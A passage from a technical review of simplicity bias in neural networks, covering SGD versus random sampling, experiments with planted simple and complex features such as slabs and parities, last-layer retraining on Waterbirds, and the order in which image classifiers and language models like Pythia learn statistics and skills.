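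The average error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling, so SGD did not improve accuracy in this test. Later comparisons were more favourable to SGD. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) argues that an influential earlier comparison gave SGD a poor initialisation. With a better initialisation, making networks wider improved the solutions found by SGD but not those found by random sampling, so the improvement came from SGD. Making networks deeper led to worse solutions with both methods, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

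*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a related result for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. Random sampling generalises when the model is deep enough relative to its width, but fails when it is wide enough relative to its depth. In experiments with three architectures and two datasets, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

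So the architecture accounts for much of the preference for simple functions, and the optimiser seems to matter most in wide networks with little data. Finetuning often uses little data, but it starts from pretrained weights, so none of these experiments directly measures finetuning's bias. Mingard and colleagues (2025) say that much of the recent progress of large language models probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

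A philosophical objection, made in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), is that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so any predictor has a simplicity bias by some measure. The sampling experiments show that networks favour outputs that compress well under particular methods, but on this view it is doubtful that this preference approximates a universal Occam's razor.

### A theorem about one separable direction

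Keeping a network's weights small can also favour simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more specific result, in which limiting the size of the weights makes a network ignore every feature but one.

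Their data has two classes and many input coordinates. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently. The first coordinate is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other, so a single threshold separates them. No single threshold on any other coordinate separates the classes, but at least one of these coordinates still separates them perfectly with a more complicated boundary. For example, that coordinate might be near 0 for one class and near +1 or −1 for the other.

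The theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, then under some technical conditions the output is proportional to

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

Only x₁ appears in this formula. The other coordinates have no effect, however many of them there are.

This happens because this kind of training converges to the network with the largest margin for a fixed total size of weights. The margin is the score of the worst-classified example, which is positive if that example is on the correct side. With γ = 1, a network that uses only the first coordinate can reach a margin of about 0.35. A network that uses only a coordinate with the values 0 and ±1 can reach just 0.10, because it needs weights to bend its output up on both sides of zero. Shifting some of the fixed total to the second coordinate would therefore not improve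 the margin.

Morwani and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in networks trained on real images, including photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They found that a small set of input directions almost entirely determined the output. When they replaced everything outside those directions with the corresponding part of another image, the prediction barely changed. But a second network trained only on what lay outside those directions still reached high accuracy, so the first network had not used all the useful information.

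The theorem assumes that the simple feature is always right. In the swans and bears example, the theorem could apply if no bear were white, but not if the training set includes polar bears.

### How more data can favour a complex rule

Marty and colleagues' compression account covers the case in which the simple feature sometimes fails. Averaged over possible training sets, the description length given earlier becomes, apart from a constant,

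L(p) + N·D(p).

As before, L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule p. N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits the rule needs per example, compared with the best possible prediction. An ideal compressor chooses the rule with the smallest total, L(p) + N·D(p). The rule is stated only once, but the extra bits from its errors add up with every example.

Suppose a simple rule has L = 20 and D = 0.30, while a complex rule has L = 500 and D = 0.06. The complex rule takes 480 more bits to state but 0.24 fewer bits per example, so their total lengths are equal at N = 480/0.24 = 2,000.

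| Training examples | Total for the simple rule | Total for the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 170 bits | 530 bits |
| 2,000 | 620 bits | 620 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,020 bits | 1,100 bits |

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch rules at the point this sum predicts. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. A rule based on colour alone needs about 0.81 extra bits per example. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more. They switched with fewer images when the colour was less reliable.

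In another version, more data made the networks less robust. Random errors in the labels meant that shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, so encoding the labels using shape took about 0.61 bits per example. The images came from two equally common sources with opposite colour codes. Green meant a low digit in one source and a high digit in the other, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. But the last column of pixels contained one of 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each source. A network that memorised all the patterns could identify the source and read the label from the colour every time.

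The networks relied mostly on shape when the training set was of intermediate size. With more data, they switched to the memorised patterns, which would not help with images from a new source. Until then, a simplicity bias had kept them from relying on the patterns, which were too complex to learn from less data. Adding more patterns increased this complexity, so the networks needed more data before they switched.

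Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a jump. The theory also covers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it can't describe a network that uses partly colour and partly shape. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers.

Marty and colleagues measured L for each feature by scrambling all the others, training networks on more and more examples, and adding up the excess loss on new examples until learning levelled off. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Learning curves for separate features predicted which one would win when they competed, but they don't explain why a feature takes few examples to learn.

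Because L depends on what the network already knows, pretraining could make the network switch to the complex rule after fewer examples. If pretraining reduced L for the complex rule above from 500 bits to 100, the two rules would tie at 80/0.24, or about 333 examples, instead of 2,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way, but all the networks in their experiments started from random weights. Their formula does not distinguish between a rule that is short in itself and one that pretraining has shortened.

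### Changing the bias

If the architecture causes much of the bias toward simple functions, changing the architecture should change the bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced untrained networks' preference for simple functions largely to the ReLU activation. In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for better activation functions. They repeatedly trained networks with a flexible activation, adjusting its shape to improve accuracy on held-out data.

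Searching for new activation functions improved image classification very little. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at a curve much like GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that was already widely used. But the new activations clearly helped when the task was to predict the digit's value as a number from the same images, and the networks that did best computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, the new activations closed the gap. Small changes in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and ReLU networks have trouble learning such jumps.

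*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* presents evidence that simpler functions generalise better. It fits polynomials to a network's outputs and calculates an "effective degree", which weights each degree by the size of its coefficient. When the image classifier ResNet18 was trained in 27 different ways, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Penalising high degrees during training also improved results in image classification, text classification and reinforcement learning.

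These findings mostly agree, since both papers find that simple functions suit image classification. They still differ partly because the papers measure different things. When a network learns a rule that is too simple for the task, the gap between its training and test accuracy can be small because it does equally badly on both.

### Low-sensitivity bias in transformers

In transformers, the simplicity bias favours functions with low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input bit or token changes. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) cites a 2022 finding that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and that this helps transformers generalise when some training labels are wrong.

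Kövér and colleagues proved that, on long enough inputs, the parameter settings that compute parity and similar functions have a total volume of zero, which is an extreme version of the volume argument. They infer that training is very unlikely to find such a function. Volume may not be the only obstacle, since parity also lacks lower-order correlations for gradient descent to start from. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes this lack as the main difficulty for simpler networks.

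Unlike the label errors discussed above, errors in the inputs can make a simple but wrong rule predict the labels better than the true rule. Suppose the true label is 1 only when three random bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 25% before the network sees it. When the network sees 111, all three bits were originally 1 with a probability of only 0.75³, or about 42%, so "always answer 0" predicts the labels better than the true rule. A preference for simple functions makes this mistake more likely. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a function designed to exploit this preference, which transformers trained on noisy inputs failed to learn correctly.

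Average sensitivity adds up the influence of all the tokens in a text, so it also leaves out how that influence is distributed. Haris and colleagues measured how strongly each token affected the output of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019, and Gemma-2B, from 2024. In texts of 256 tokens, only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and together they accounted for at least half of it. Haris and colleagues propose measuring how stable the output is when noise affects all the tokens at once. Training models to have more of this kind of stability cut the time they needed to generalise by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction.

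Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, asked whether the standard transformer has the right bias for language. They replaced its main nonlinear functions, GeLU and softmax, with curves fitted to a particular task and trained new models from scratch. On addition and nested arithmetic, the altered transformers learned two to three times as fast. But the improvements rarely transferred to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered models did worse than a standard transformer. On English text and code, the gains were small but consistent, and they transferred much better between datasets.

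## Experiments with planted simple and complex features

Researchers test whether networks rely on simple features rather than complex ones by building datasets in which they know every feature. They plant a simple feature and a complex one, choose how well each predicts the label, and train a network from random weights. Most of the evidence that a network can ignore a complex feature altogether comes from such experiments.

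### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah and colleagues built synthetic datasets out of coordinates that each predict a two-class label perfectly. In a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a slab coordinate, the classes alternate in stripes, so five stripes need four cuts and seven need six. A typical dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. They rotated the data at random so that no single input to the network corresponded to a feature.

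After training, they scrambled either the linear coordinate or all the slab coordinates. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked one class above the other, using AUC, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Scrambling the linear coordinate cut the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5. Scrambling every slab coordinate left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores, so the slabs had little effect even on the network's confidence. A network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result when one simple feature competed with 249 complex ones.

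The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs, because the same networks reached 100% accuracy using slabs alone when Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate. The result also held for convolutional and recurrent networks, for four activation functions, and for initial weights between a tenth and ten times the usual size. Adam and SGD gave the same result, so if Adam weakens simplicity bias, the effect was too small to matter here.

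The linear coordinate needs fewer cuts than the slab coordinates. It is also simpler in that it is the only coordinate whose mean differs between the two classes, which gives gradient descent a signal from the first step. A dataset with one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates is more informative because each coordinate has the same mean and variance in both classes. The networks still relied on the five-slab coordinate alone, so they can evidently prefer a feature that needs four cuts over features that need six.

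The image version stacks a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the digits, the accuracy of four standard image classifiers fell to chance. Scrambling the photographs did not change their accuracy. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

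A network can ignore the other features without losing training accuracy as long as the simple feature is perfect. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which lowered its accuracy to 95%, and combined it with 49 seven-slab coordinates that were each fully predictive. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network. The best networks still classified only about 95% of the test examples correctly, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear coordinate was scrambled. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98% to 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions. In the swan example, such a network would memorise individual polar bears instead of learning shape.

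This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks behave like ideal compressors. The linear coordinate could not predict the labels of about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and recording those labels takes about 4,000 bits. A seven-slab rule would probably take only a few hundred bits, but gradient descent did not find it while the linear coordinate was present.

Averaging several networks did not help either. In a version where the linear coordinate predicted the correct label only 75% of the time, ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy, because every network made the same mistakes.

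### Predictivity and availability

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found signs of the preference in untrained networks. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen passed the images through two image classifiers with random weights, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained linear decoders on the upper layers. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

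They then trained the classifiers on labels that two of the features predicted equally well. Colour ended up more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, the same ranking as before training. In some layers, the less decodable feature was harder to decode than it had been at the start, so training had partly suppressed it. Three features are too few to establish a rule, but the matching rankings suggest that how easily a feature can be extracted at the start of training helps determine which feature ends up more decodable. If so, pretraining could change which feature that is.

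Another experiment used 32-bit strings, with a linear feature in one half and an exclusive-or feature in the other. The exclusive-or feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but in some cases a less predictive linear feature still suppressed it.

Hermann and colleagues later varied predictivity and availability separately. In their main experiments both features were linear, and they made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. The more predictive feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut matched it 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This excess reliance grew with network depth. It was small in linear networks, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

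They also derived the direction of this bias for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the factor that multiplies the feature and μ is the distance of each class mean from the boundary, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation approximates the network's kernel and assumes that each class has little spread, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

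The same thing happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. A ResNet-18 classifier relied more on the object that covered more pixels, even when the smaller object's colour was the better predictor. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made classifiers better at recognising birds on the wrong background. Size and contrast can therefore make a network rely on one feature over another that is just as simple or simpler.

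### When a network needs both features

In the experiments described so far, a network could do well by using only one feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes networks trained to output both features separately, so that the features did not compete. The simple feature was the value of one bit, and the complex feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

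The simple feature nevertheless explained much more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share grew while the network was learning the complex one. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the simple feature, and almost no trace of parity. Anyone inspecting the network this way could conclude that it had learned only the simple feature.

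The order of learning accounts for part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on parity first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Much of the rest arises because a network can compute parity in many ways. For example, it can represent particular patterns of the four bits and combine them only at the output. When they trained the networks on parity first and also counted variation due to any of the 16 patterns, the gap disappeared.

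There were exceptions. ResNets trained to report colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest. Small fully connected networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout (which switches off random units during training) ended up slightly biased towards the complex feature.

### Complex features that networks learn but barely use

Even when scrambling a feature does not change a network's output, the network may still compute that feature in its inner layers and give it almost no weight in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on a small dataset in which the simple feature no longer predicted the label.

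One set of experiments used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed one of a pair that was harder to tell apart: a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half predicted every training label, the networks got 0% on the worst group of test images, those whose halves indicated different labels. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but failed for the vehicles, where the difference in complexity was greatest. When the top half predicted only 99% of the training labels, retraining worked for all three pairs, almost as well as training on the bottom half alone.

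Their results on Waterbirds show the same gap between learning a feature and using it. Accuracy is for the worst group, in per cent.

| Background matches bird in training | Test on full pictures | Test on birds against plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases, but a misleading background overrode that ability. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have had good features for birds from the start. The networks trained on stacked images were not pretrained.

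In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) followed this process during training. In one experiment, the label was always the parity of ten bits, and it matched the parity of four other bits 90% of the time. The network learned the four-bit parity first and the ten-bit parity much later. Different neurons computed the two features. Retraining the last layer worked because it reduced the weight on the neurons that computed the simple feature.

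Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much the simple feature slows learning of the complex one. Once the network has learned the simple feature, the gradient towards the complex feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of examples on which the simple feature agrees with the label. This factor is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99. This is gradient starvation again, but it delays learning without preventing it, and even at 99% agreement the networks eventually computed the ten-bit parity perfectly.

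The networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the slabs, even though the linear coordinate was wrong more often than that. A likely reason is that they were trained on a fixed set of examples, so they could memorise the exceptions, leaving little error to drive further learning. Qiu and colleagues drew new examples at every step, which made memorising the exceptions impossible.

The two stages are not always distinct. When Qiu and colleagues replaced parity with "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one term at a time, the network learned the simple and complex features side by side. Learning the complex feature also did not always displace the simple one, which faded when it agreed with the label about 60% of the time but persisted when agreement was high.

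Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks to name the object in a photograph that was paired with a digit. The digit was the simple feature, and it was useful but not sufficient, because during training one digit always appeared with either a car or a cat, and another with either a truck or a dog. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and kind of photograph. When the digit was the one that had appeared with cars and cats, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it labeled 99% of the dogs "cat." It had used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and the photograph to choose between them.

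Retraining the last layer raised the accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on photographs alone. The remaining gap fits what the training data required. The network could tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time, which was all it needed once it had identified the digit. During training, it never had to tell a car from a truck without using the digit.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found a similar limit in medical data. Retraining the last layer could improve performance on the worst groups, but the model remained susceptible to spurious features. Relying only on a simple feature therefore seems to be an extreme case, most likely when that feature predicts every training label correctly or the network can memorise the exceptions.

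### Noisy parity in fully connected networks and transformers

Much of this evidence comes from fully connected networks and image classifiers. *Sometimes less is more*, from October 2026, compares small fully connected networks with small transformers on planted parities. Each feature is a string of bits. About half the bits count towards the parity, and the network has to learn which ones. A feature is harder to learn when its string is longer and less predictive when some labels are wrong.

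With a single feature and 8,000 examples, both architectures reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network learned strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse unless it also trained for more steps. The table gives the transformer's training and test accuracy on an 18-bit string, in per cent.

| Examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Steps in proportion to examples: training | Steps in proportion to examples: test |
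|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer did no better than chance, even on its training data. The same transformer learned the feature perfectly in 100,000 steps, so it had enough capacity but needed more training. Both conditions in the 8,000-example row use 10,000 steps, so the five-point difference in test accuracy gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

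The transformers coped better with wrong labels, which the fully connected networks tended to memorise, but long strings hindered them more. This fits transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity functions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

In another test, the data contained an eight-bit feature with a predictivity of 85% and a second feature whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures always learned to use the more predictive feature, even when it was longer. A harder dataset had five short features, each right 60% of the time, and one longer feature that was always right. If the short features err independently, a majority vote among them is right only about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples,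 both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but usually failed to use the longer feature when it had ten or more bits.

When the short distractor features had only two bits each, both architectures could use the perfect feature when it was up to 12 bits long. The simplest distractors therefore did the least harm, whereas Qiu and colleagues had found that simpler spurious features slow learning more. One possible reason is that shorter distractors also give the network fewer irrelevant bits to sort through. With new examples at every step, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

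### Suppressing the simple feature

If a simple feature makes it harder for a network to learn a complex one, suppressing the simple one during training should help. Tiwari and Shenoy do this with their feature sieve. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from the features that layer already represents. Then they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it until its predictions are uniform across the classes, which erases the features it was using. Training alternates between the two steps.

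On images that pair digits with cars and trucks, the sieve made the digit harder to decode from the upper layers and the photograph easier. This is evidence that the network was able to learn the photograph but the digit interfered. Removing the linear coordinate from the slab data had shown the same effect more directly.

The sieve also improved accuracy on natural images, by about 3% in relative terms on a dataset of human activities in unfamiliar settings and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a collection of images that standard classifiers get wrong. These gains are weaker evidence about simplicity, because the erased features may have been harmful for being spurious, whether or not they were simple. The sieve erases anything that a small network can extract from the chosen layer, and Tiwari and Shenoy chose the layer and the strength of erasure by validation accuracy.

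Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, keep the simple feature in the data but remove the training signal for learning it again. They train one network to learn the easy patterns, freeze it, and add the logarithms of its predicted probabilities to a second network's scores during training. Suppose the frozen network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a bird in its usual setting and 0.05 for a bird in the wrong one. At the start, the second network's gradient is then 19 times as large on the unusual picture, so it learns mostly from the exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi use the two networks to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training examples. A new network trained on that tenth had a worst-group accuracy 11% higher than one trained in the standard way.

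Starting weights also affect which features a network relies on. A network that has already learned a complex feature can keep some of its reliance on it when a simpler one becomes available. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slab coordinates until its accuracy was perfect, then replaced a slab coordinate it was not using with a linear one and trained it further. The network came to rely on the linear coordinate as well, but still relied partly on the slabs. When they started from weights no more than halfway from random ones to the trained ones, the network ended up relying only on the linear coordinate.

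### How planted features differ from natural ones

Experimenters choose planted features to differ in complexity, but the features can differ in other ways too. White digits on a black background are simpler than photographs of trucks, but they also have more contrast and vary less within each class. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that contrast alone could give the digits an advantage. The slab datasets control for such differences better, but they look nothing like real data.

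Researchers also choose to make the planted features equally predictive. Two natural features seldom predict a label equally well, and a simple feature seldom predicts it perfectly. This matters because Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the complex feature in all of their stacked datasets once 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

Qiu and colleagues point out a related problem with common benchmarks, which is that their spurious features tend to be much simpler than the features that define the label. Several methods for reducing reliance on spurious features depend on this difference in complexity, because they assume that the examples a network gets wrong early in training are the ones where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. When Qiu and colleagues tested such methods on features of more similar complexity, the methods failed to identify those examples and no longer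 improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

Finally, planted features occupy separate inputs, or separate parts of an image, so an experimenter can scramble one and leave the other intact. In natural text, topic, style and facts share the same words. For example, replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" changes the style and keeps the fact, but also removes a strong clue that the topic is medicine.

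## The order of learning observed in ordinary training runs

Researchers can find out what a network learned first by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and comparing what each copy gets right. This works even with ordinary photographs and text, which come without a list of their features.

### Image classifiers

A large network can fit pure noise, so it might also learn real data by memorising it. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested this by training a network on handwritten digits 100 times, each time from new starting weights and for a single pass through the data. Across runs, the network consistently classified many digits correctly and many others incorrectly. When the images were random noise, the examples differed in difficulty only about as much as chance would predict. Real digits share patterns that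 a network can learn in one pass, whereas it has to memorise each noise image separately.

Memorising also took more capacity. With clean digits, accuracy on new images was already close to its best at 4,096 hidden units per layer, but larger networks did better when noise images were mixed into the training set. Arpit and colleagues found the same trend for photographs mixed with noise images, but not for photographs with random labels.

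The patterns that a network picks up early could still be complicated. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, therefore measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. If F stands for the network's answers, L for the linear classifier's answers and Y for the true labels, the explained part is

I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

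The first term is the information, in bits, that the network's answers provide about the labels. The second is the information they add once the linear classifier's answers are known. Suppose both classifiers get 75% of a balanced two-class task right, so the first term is about 0.19 bits. If they always agree, the second term is zero, and the linear classifier explains all of the network's success. If their errors are independent, the second term is 0.14 bits, and the linear classifier explains only 24%.

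One of the tasks was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network became as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of its success. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The 80% is somewhat inflated, because on this task Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier that best matched the network. The explained part then stayed roughly constant while the network went on to fit all its training examples, so the network kept what it had learned early and added to it. The networks of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, never learned more than the simple feature.

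Refinetti and colleagues trained image classifiers on artificial substitutes for CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real photographs. The simplest substitute kept only the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on it classified real photographs as well as one trained on real photographs, so the latter had gained nothing from any other statistic by then. Networks trained on substitutes from two image generators, which also capture higher-order statistics, matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

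A network can come to use more complex statistics of its data without computing a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line. The direction of the line depended at first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

They repeated the photograph experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which learned much faster but in the same order. This matters for finetuning because it shows that the order does not depend on starting from small random weights. The experiment leaves open whether pretraining had already made the low-order statistics easier to use.

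*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. Each altered image came from one class but had been changed so that the class's means and covariances matched those of another. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the class whose statistics they matched, where guessing would give 10%. Later in training, networks did this much less often. Network size had very little effect on how this rate changed during training.

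### When a preference for simple features appears

These experiments measure what a network has learned, but not which features it relies on most. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) studied both in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The study extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the network's second-to-last layer. A feature counted as complex if a linear decoder could read it only from the later layers. The simple features included detectors for sky, sea and watermarks, and the most complex ones responded to whiskers and insect legs.

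Complex features tended to become readable later in training, but with many exceptions, as the correlation was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues also calculated each feature's importance, meaning its average contribution to the score of a class. After the first pass through the training data, the important features were no simpler than the others. By the end of training, the network relied mainly on simple ones. A network can therefore learn simple features earlier without relying on them more at that stage.

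The most important 1% of features also became simpler as training went on, meaning that earlier layers came to represent them. Some features may therefore be simple because the network relies on them, not the other way round. However, Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the network may have replaced complex features instead of simplifying them. They also studied only one network and note that their measure can overstate complexity early in training.

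### Language models

In text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of short runs of tokens. A run of n tokens is called an n-gram, and a run of two is a bigram. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* proves that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to the statistics used for images. A text can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of a position and a token, which is one if the token is in that position. The average of an entry over many texts is how often that token appears in that position. The average of the product of two entries is how often both tokens appear in their respective positions. Single-token frequencies are therefore first-order statistics, and bigram frequencies are second-order ones.

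The researchers generated text from these frequencies alone and used it to test Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The loss on text generated from bigrams fell until between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. At the low point, the models' predictions resemble those of a bigram table, so they do well on text made from one. Once the models learn to use longer contexts, their predictions fit proper sentences, and they do worse on text that has none.

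The final fall in loss probably comes from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a text while reading it. The largest, 12-billion-parameter model's loss dropped over the course of each generated sequence at late checkpoints but not at early ones. This evidence is correlational, and the times match only roughly. The overall loss on bigram text began its final fall after about step 1,000, but the drop within bigram sequences appeared only after step 8,000. In smaller models the loss rose again late in training, perhaps because they had less room to keep the early statistics.

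A model can keep its knowledge of bigrams while its loss on bigram text rises. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of parameters that still predict like a bigram table when all the others are set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough in every model, not counting token embeddings. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the bigram subnetwork was most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model most resembled a bigram table. The subnetwork was still there at the end of training, and removing it badly damaged the model's predictions.

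The finished model therefore depends on the early feature. The feature is not especially small, since its 10 million parameters are more than the 8.4 million that LoRA trained in the first section's example. The parameter count also depends on the search. Chang and Bergen found less accurate bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, so the search accounts for some of the match.

Bigrams cover only neighbouring tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions among tokens anywhere in a text. They built transformers in which n layers can capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so two layers capture interactions among up to three tokens, four layers up to nine and six layers up to 33. They used these models to rewrite children's stories, keeping only the interactions each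 model could capture. The two-layer model produced sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones. Its loss on the three-way versions stopped improving after about 10,000 steps, and its loss on the nine-way versions after about 30,000. On the 33-way versions it was still improving at 100,000 steps. The order was the same for a small model trained to predict the next token. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that some higher-order structure may have survived in the versions meant to lack it, because the rewriting started from real stories and replaced one word at a time.

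### The order in which skills arrive

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change the case of letters, then to change the forms of words, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic was among the last tasks they learned.

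The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on much more code, had a correlation of 0.87. The general order therefore stays similar even when the training data differs considerably.

Liu and colleagues also built composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which combines changing a word's form with capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the composite task no earlier than either component. It learned the composite task before one component in 19 cases and before both in three.

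Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned when the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. This favours the expected order, because a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, completes both only 72% of the time. The composite task would then be learned later even if combining the steps required no extra learning. When they instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best accuracy on the task, the agreement between models dropped substantially. They suggest this is because a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. Either way, the observed order depends partly on which threshold researchers use.

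### Simple or merely frequent

Most of the evidence above also fits Biderman and colleagues' suggestion that networks favour frequent patterns. Arpit and colleagues compared patterns shared by many images with noise images that have nothing in common. In text, a short run of tokens is at least as frequent as any longer run that contains it, so "of the" cannot be rarer than "of the patients". A model that learned n-grams purely in order of frequency would therefore tend to learn short ones sooner. The two-layer linear network also tends to learn frequent patterns sooner, whatever their complexity.

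Frequency alone cannot explain the order of learning, because complexity can evidently determine it when frequency is equal, at least for parity. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiment, both parities were present in every string, but the network learned the simpler one first, even though it was less predictive.

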